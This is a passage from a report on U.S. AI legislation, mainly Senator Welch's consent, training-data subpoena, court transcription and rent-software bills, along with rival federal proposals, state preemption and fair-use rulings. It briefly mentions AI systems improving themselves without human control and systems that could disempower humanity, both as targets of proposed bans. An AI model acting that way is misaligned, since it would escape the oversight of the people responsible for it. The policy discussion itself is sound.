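The 2023 bill by Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren is the closest to Welch's. It would also create a commission, but the largest platforms would need a license from it and could lose that license for repeated, serious misconduct. Losing a license is a stronger threat than a fine, but the license applies to the company and does not require approval of each new product. At the January 2024 hearing, Welch spoke as if he, Bennet, Graham and Warren had a single proposal for an agency, although they had two bills.

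Bernie Sanders, Vermont's other senator, wants much more drastic regulation. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, released a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that companies could face a "corporate death penalty."

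According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of this definition is broad enough that it might ban models already on sale.

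The new department would monitor models throughout their development, a power S. 1671 does not clearly give the Commission. It would be a cabinet agency under the president, so *Slaughter* changes little about its design. Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress.

Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a narrower plan in the Senate that month. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision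 in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text.

The draft targets the risk that a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, which Welch's bill mostly does not address. It would do little about addictive feeds or a marketplace that mistreats its sellers, so Congress could pass both bills without much overlap. The draft would also override state AI laws, which is a harder issue for Welch.

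### State laws and a single national rule

Congress can override state law, and many Republicans and technology companies want it to do so for AI. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. News From The States reported that the Senate version would have required states to set aside their AI laws to get federal broadband money. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Senators Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the voting.

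On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. According to Mondaq, Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, so Welch voted to remove it. Cruz also voted to remove it, though he had wanted the moratorium, so the vote is weak evidence of any one senator's views.

In January 2026, Welch joined Ed Markey of Massachusetts and nine other senators on the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would prohibit the administration from carrying out an executive order President Trump had signed the previous month. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband money. Welch said in his office's *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (2026) that the order endangered consumers "by tying states' hands." He also wanted Congress to work on federal policies. The sponsors filed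 the bill as an amendment to a spending package too, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii later led a separate bill to repeal the order.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that AI companies sell the same product everywhere. If every state has different rules, a company must either build several versions or follow the strictest state, whose legislature then sets policy for people who never elected it. Large companies can afford lawyers to handle the differences more easily than startups can. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal AI law should override state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating."

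That argument is strongest for rules on how companies build and test the largest models, since a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state. It is weaker for state laws on deepfakes or robocalls, which Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, mentioned after the 2025 vote. It also depends on Congress having federal rules to replace the state laws, and the moratorium had almost none. The 2026 draft offers a federal duty of care, but if it dealt only with catastrophic risks and overrode state laws on other subjects, people would lose those state protections without getting federal ones to replace them.

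A senator can oppose the executive order and still support a federal law that overrides some state rules. Klobuchar did roughly that when she co-sponsored Markey's bill and then joined the talks with Thune and Cruz. Welch's support for Markey's bill therefore does not show how he would vote on their draft. His own platform bill has no general clause overriding state law.

### Plans for the next Congress

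Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, and AI has become part of the contest. On November 19, John Hickenlooper, Bennet's fellow senator from Colorado, asked both men in a letter for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation." In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he called for outside evaluation of AI models and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. He also proposed a Senate select committee on AI. The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to set rules quickly.

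Van Hollen responded with a plan to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, create a joint committee of both chambers and have existing committees examine the industry more closely, as Giella (2026) reported on November 23 in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. The bills would require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and make developers liable for harm. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also wants a joint committee, modeled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee atomic energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting a caucus on AI safety.

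Schumer's record is an issue in the race. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) called his private 2023 AI forums a consequential mistake and said the next leader should work in public.

Neither Hickenlooper's letter nor the three steps in Van Hollen's plan mention a new regulator. A congressional committee can investigate companies and draft bills, but it can't issue binding rules, so Welch's complaint that Congress moves too slowly would still apply. He and Bennet will have to persuade their own party that AI needs a permanent agency as well as a committee.

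They will also need Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. Trump could veto whatever passed. If he signed a bill like S. 1671, he would nominate the first commissioners and could remove them at will until his term ends in January 2029. A Democratic Senate could refuse to confirm his choices, but the Commission could not act without a quorum.

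## Welch's bills on personal data, copyright and AI in the courts

Welch's other AI bills would not need a new agency. The AI CONSENT Act would rely on the FTC, and the TRAIN Act would rely on the federal courts. He has also backed smaller bills on court transcripts and rents.

### Consent before training

Welch and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the AI CONSENT Act as S. 3975 on March 19, 2024. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Opt-in, Notification, Standards, and Ethical Norms for Training Act* (2024), would give the FTC a year to write rules. Companies could not use personal data to train AI, or sell it for that purpose, without express informed consent.

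A company would first have to explain clearly how it planned to use the data. It could not hide the request in its terms of service or treat closing a window as agreement. Refusing could not take more steps than accepting, and the company could not reduce its service for people who refused. Anyone who agreed could withdraw consent at any time, and the company would then have to delete that person's data from its training datasets.

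All of these rules would be mandatory, unlike most of those in S. 1671. A company that broke them could face civil penalties from the FTC, but the bill gives individuals no right to sue. It would leave stronger state protections in place.

The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Luján Introduce Bill to Require Online Platforms Receive Consumers' Consent* (2024) presented the bill as one for online platforms, but the bill's text would cover most businesses the FTC oversees, including carmakers and supermarkets. It would not cover banks, airlines or most nonprofits. The bill also applies to AI that makes predictions or recommendations, not only AI that generates content. An online shop would therefore need its customers' consent before training a fraud detector on their purchases, and fraudsters would presumably refuse. The bill has no security exception, and a new version would need one.

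However, the bill protects only the data a company collects from people while they use its products. If someone describes an illness on a public forum, the forum would need consent to sell the post to an AI developer for training, but a developer that copied the post from the open web would not need consent under the bill, because the person was not using the developer's product. The bill could therefore make scraping more attractive than buying data from a company that asks permission.

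The bill also doesn't require a company to change a model it has already trained. If a user withdrew consent, the company would delete the user's messages from its datasets, but the model could keep what it had learned from them. The FTC has gone further in some cases. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models built with users' photos. The bill preserves the FTC's existing powers, so the agency could seek the same remedy against a company that never asked for consent. That remedy would be harder to justify if a user had agreed and later withdrew consent.

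Companies would not need consent for data that they could not reasonably link to a person or device. The bill's strict definition of "de-identified data" requires a company to publicly promise not to re-identify anyone and to bind buyers to the same terms. But the bill uses that definition only for a study the FTC would have to conduct, not in the consent rule. A company could remove names and other identifiers and argue that the rest was no longer personal data, without meeting either requirement.

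Welch said the public should not be "caught in the crossfire of a data arms race." Two consumer groups, the National Consumers League and Public Citizen, endorsed the bill. Eden Iscil of the League argued that people should be able to refuse when developers want to train AI on their video calls. Video calls are a good example for the bill, because callers can't easily switch services when an employer or doctor has chosen the one they use.

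The main argument against the bill is that most people ignore consent requests, so companies would lose data from many users who would not have minded sharing it. That could make products worse, especially for groups who rarely opt in. An opt-out rule would preserve more data, but it would also count people who never noticed the choice as willing. The bill sensibly asks the FTC to limit consent fatigue, but this is difficult when every company needs its own permission.

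S. 3975 went to the Commerce Committee and expired with the 118th Congress. Other members have since proposed similar rules for chatbots. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a House bill by Valerie Foushee and a Senate bill by Mark Kelly and James Justice. Both would require companies to get users' affirmative consent before training on their information, and Foushee's would ban training on minors' chats.

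### A songwriter's subpoena

The TRAIN Act, which Welch reintroduced as S. 2455 on July 24, 2025, would let a songwriter find out whether an AI developer trained its model on her songs without first filing a lawsuit. She might suspect this after hearing an AI music service produce a chorus very much like one of hers, but she can't see the training data.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), a songwriter could bring a proposed administrative subpoena for an AI developer's records to the clerk of any federal district court. She would have to swear that she believed in good faith that the developer had used at least one of her songs, that she wanted the records to check, and that she would use them only to protect her rights. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to sign the subpoena without a judge first deciding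 whether her suspicion was reasonable.

The developer would have to provide copies of her songs from its training data, or records identifying them "with certainty." The bill requires the developer to act "expeditiously" but sets no specific deadline. Under the ordinary rules for subpoenas, the developer could ask a judge to cancel or narrow the request.

She could obtain information only about her own works, and she could not show the records to anyone else "without proper authorization or consent." The bill doesn't specify whose consent she would need, or whether she could show the records to her own lawyer. The court could penalize her if she had made the request in bad faith, but not for an honest mistake.

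If the developer refused to comply, the court could enforce the subpoena and hold the developer in contempt. The refusal would also create a rebuttable presumption that the developer "made copies" of her work. IP Update's *TRAIN Act targets transparency in generative AI training practices* (2026), a law-firm article, describes this as a presumption that the developer used the work for training, which is not quite the bill's wording. The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025) is more exact.

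A presumption of copying does not establish infringement. Copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use, which depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The developer could therefore admit that it had copied her songs and still win. The presumption would be a mild threat to a company already relying on fair use, and contempt would be a more serious one.

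The bill would not pay the songwriter. She would have to negotiate a license or settlement, or win an infringement lawsuit, and in most cases she would need to register her songs with the Copyright Office before suing. Welch blurred this when he said in his office's *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025) that a copyright owner whose work had trained AI "should get compensated." Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had worked with him on privacy, was closer to the text when she said creators could "seek compensation."

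The bill sets no record-keeping standards, although David Israelite, head of the National Music Publishers' Association, praised it for "instituting precise record-keeping standards." A developer could delete its training data before anyone asked for it. The presumption might encourage companies to keep records, but the bill doesn't make clear whether a company without records would be failing to comply.

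### The 2024 and 2025 versions

Welch introduced the first TRAIN Act, the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act*, in the U.S. Senate in late 2024. It had the same basic procedure as the later version but fewer protections for companies receiving subpoenas.

| Subject | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Original sponsors | Welch alone | Welch, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Adam Schiff |
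| Who must respond | Anyone who develops or deploys a generative AI model | Those who build, own or substantially modify a model and also handle its training data |
| Other people's works | No explicit ban on requesting them | Explicit ban |
| Confidentiality | No specific rule | The requester may not share the records without authorization or consent |
| Requests in bad faith | No specific penalty | The court may impose sanctions |

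The most useful change is probably in who must respond to a subpoena. Under the 2024 text, a restaurant chain that used another company's chatbot could have been subpoenaed for training records it never had. The 2025 version also exempts noncommercial users, but it can still apply to a small company that retrains an existing model on its own data.

Blackburn and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gave the bill the bipartisan support that Welch's platform bill lacks. In January 2026, Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House companion, H.R. 7209. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), has the same operative wording as the Senate bill.

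Neither bill had moved beyond introduction by August 3, 2026, according to Steptoe. On November 26, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still listed TRAIN among the proposals before Congress. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### The piracy subpoena as a model

Welch's office compared the TRAIN procedure to one that copyright owners already use against internet piracy. Section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, lets an owner ask a court clerk for a subpoena to an online service. Much of TRAIN's wording comes from that section, including the sworn declaration and the clerk's limited role.

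The piracy subpoena requires a service to name a customer who has allegedly infringed a copyright, and the owner must first identify the infringing material. TRAIN would instead require a developer to produce evidence about its own conduct, and the owner would need only a good faith belief that the evidence existed. This is a larger demand on weaker grounds, though it is hard to see how the songwriter could be more specific about a dataset she has never seen.

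Courts have limited the piracy subpoena. In *RIAA v. Verizon* (2003), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it does not apply to an internet provider that only carries its customers' traffic, because the provider has no stored material to remove. Another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, agreed in *In re Charter Communications* (2005). That limit would not help AI developers, because TRAIN names them directly.

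In a more relevant comment, the Eighth Circuit worried that Congress might be invading the judiciary's power by compelling a clerk to issue subpoenas when no lawsuit was under way, but it did not decide the question. TRAIN would also compel clerks to do this, so the first recipients of its subpoenas would probably raise that objection.

A developer might also cite a 2022 case in which a California judge, Vince Chhabria, refused to enforce a piracy subpoena for an anonymous Twitter user's name, partly because the user's posts appeared to be fair use. TRAIN leaves less room for a fair use argument, because the songwriter would only have to allege that the developer had used her songs, not that it had infringed her copyright. The Twitter case also involved a right to speak anonymously, which a developer's training records do not.

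### Private requests or public notice

Music companies, unions and authors' groups support TRAIN because copyright owners can't enforce their rights against copying they don't know about. The endorsers include Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group, which can already afford to sue and demand evidence during the case. A songwriter without a legal department would gain more from the bill, since a court can dismiss a lawsuit that lacks enough facts before the plaintiff gets to demand evidence.

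Developers would have reasons to resist. They often treat the contents of their training data as a trade secret, and TRAIN's confidentiality rule would be hard to enforce if thousands of people held pieces of the same records. The bill also doesn't limit the number of subpoenas or make requesters pay for the searches. A startup might struggle to answer a large number of subpoenas, though a large company could automate its answers.

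In June 2026, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a related objection to A.B. 412, a California bill that would require developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. In an article on Techdirt's *ai training* page, he called this practically impossible, because the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works and ownership information online is often missing or wrong. He warned that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies.

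TRAIN avoids part of this problem because the owner names the works to look for. Searching for 20 named songs is much easier than identifying the owner of every recording in a dataset. A song can still be hard to identify "with certainty" if a fan uploaded it under the wrong title.

Mullin's objection applies more directly to the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act, which Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced on February 10, 2026. The bill would require companies to notify the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, about copyrighted works they used to train generative AI. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which advocates strong intellectual property rights, welcomed the bill as an important step toward transparency.

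CLEAR requires public notice in advance, whereas TRAIN lets owners who already suspect their work was used get a private answer. A CLEAR notice might tell the songwriter about a model she had never heard of, without her having to make a sworn statement. But developers would have to do far more under CLEAR, much of it for works whose owners never check the notices. Schiff sponsors both bills, and Congress could pass both. Owners could then use TRAIN to check whether a company's public notice was complete.

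### What the fair-use rulings mean for TRAIN

Courts have so far ruled differently on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. If they decide that it generally is, the songwriter could prove that a developer had used her songs and still have no claim.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal judge in California held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He also wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many cases.

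On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court found that this was not fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI.

TRAIN would provide only some of the evidence that matters under these decisions. After *Bartz*, the songwriter would want to know whether the developer had bought her recordings or taken them from a pirate site. The bill would require the developer to identify her songs but not to reveal where it got them, although a copied file might contain clues. After *Kadrey*, she would also need evidence that AI songs were hurting the market for hers, which training records alone could not provide. A new version of the bill could fix the first problem by requiring developers to disclose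 the source and date of each copy.

The government has taken the developers' side on the main question. In September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in the lawsuits brought by authors and news publishers, Giella reported. Mike Masnick, on Techdirt's *fair use* page, distrusted the department's motives but agreed with its legal argument. He warned that a ruling against training would also threaten search engines, book scanning and research that analyzes large collections of text. On October 29, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief for the other side.

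Copyright owners are filing AI lawsuits without waiting for the TRAIN Act. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (Kim, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, reported that new AI lawsuits that month came mostly from music publishers. The Alliance's November review, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), counted eight more AI lawsuits.

The White House believes that AI training does not violate copyright law, but in March 2026 it asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. TRAIN could fit within that request, since it would give copyright owners information without changing fair use rules. Its Republican co-sponsors want to go further. Hawley's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act and a draft bill by Blackburn would make companies liable for some training on copyrighted material.

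### Court transcripts and rents

In March 2026, Welch joined the lead sponsor, Mississippi Republican Roger Wicker, on S. 4154, a bill about software that turns courtroom speech into text. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), would create a 15-member task force to report within 18 months on accuracy, cost, privacy and security. The task force would examine whether the software changes the words of people with accents or speech impediments, and whether AI transcripts need a label. Courts could keep using the software in the meantime.

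The bill to examine the use of AI speech-to-text covers both state and federal courts, though *Wicker, Welch, Hageman Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Examine Use of AI Speech-to-Text* (2026), from Welch's office, mentions only federal courts. The Justice Department would create the bill's task force through its research agency, the National Institute of Justice, although FedScoop reported that the judiciary would create it.

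Eleven members would come from outside the federal government, and none of them could have ties to AI companies. One of the eleven would belong to a professional association for people who make court records, some of whom could lose work to the software. The bill therefore guards against ties to AI companies more carefully than against this other conflict of interest. It had made no progress after its introduction, according to congress.wiki's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026*.

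Welch has also worked with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, on bills about software that recommends rents. The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch and Wyden Introduce Legislation to Crack Down on Companies* (2024) announced their first in January 2024. They followed it in November 2025 with the End Rent Fixing Act, S. 3207. Wyden is the sponsor of the 2025 bill, though Welch's office put Welch's name first both times.

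The sponsors' main targets are RealPage and Yardi, which sell software to landlords. If several landlords give one company their rents and lease dates, its software can recommend prices to all of them, and they may stop competing without speaking to each other. Wyden compared this to fixing prices "over cigars and whiskey in a private club," according to Capitol Releases.

The *End Rent Fixing Act of 2025* would make it an automatic antitrust violation to run such a service or knowingly pay for one. Tenants would not have to prove that the arrangement had harmed competition overall, and those who won could collect three times their losses. A landlord could still use software that relied only on the landlord's own data.

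The bill would also affect companies outside housing. One section would make it harder for judges to dismiss any lawsuit under the main federal ban on agreements that restrain trade, by bringing back a lenient test that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2007. Those companies would have a reason to oppose that section even if they had no objection to the rest of the bill.
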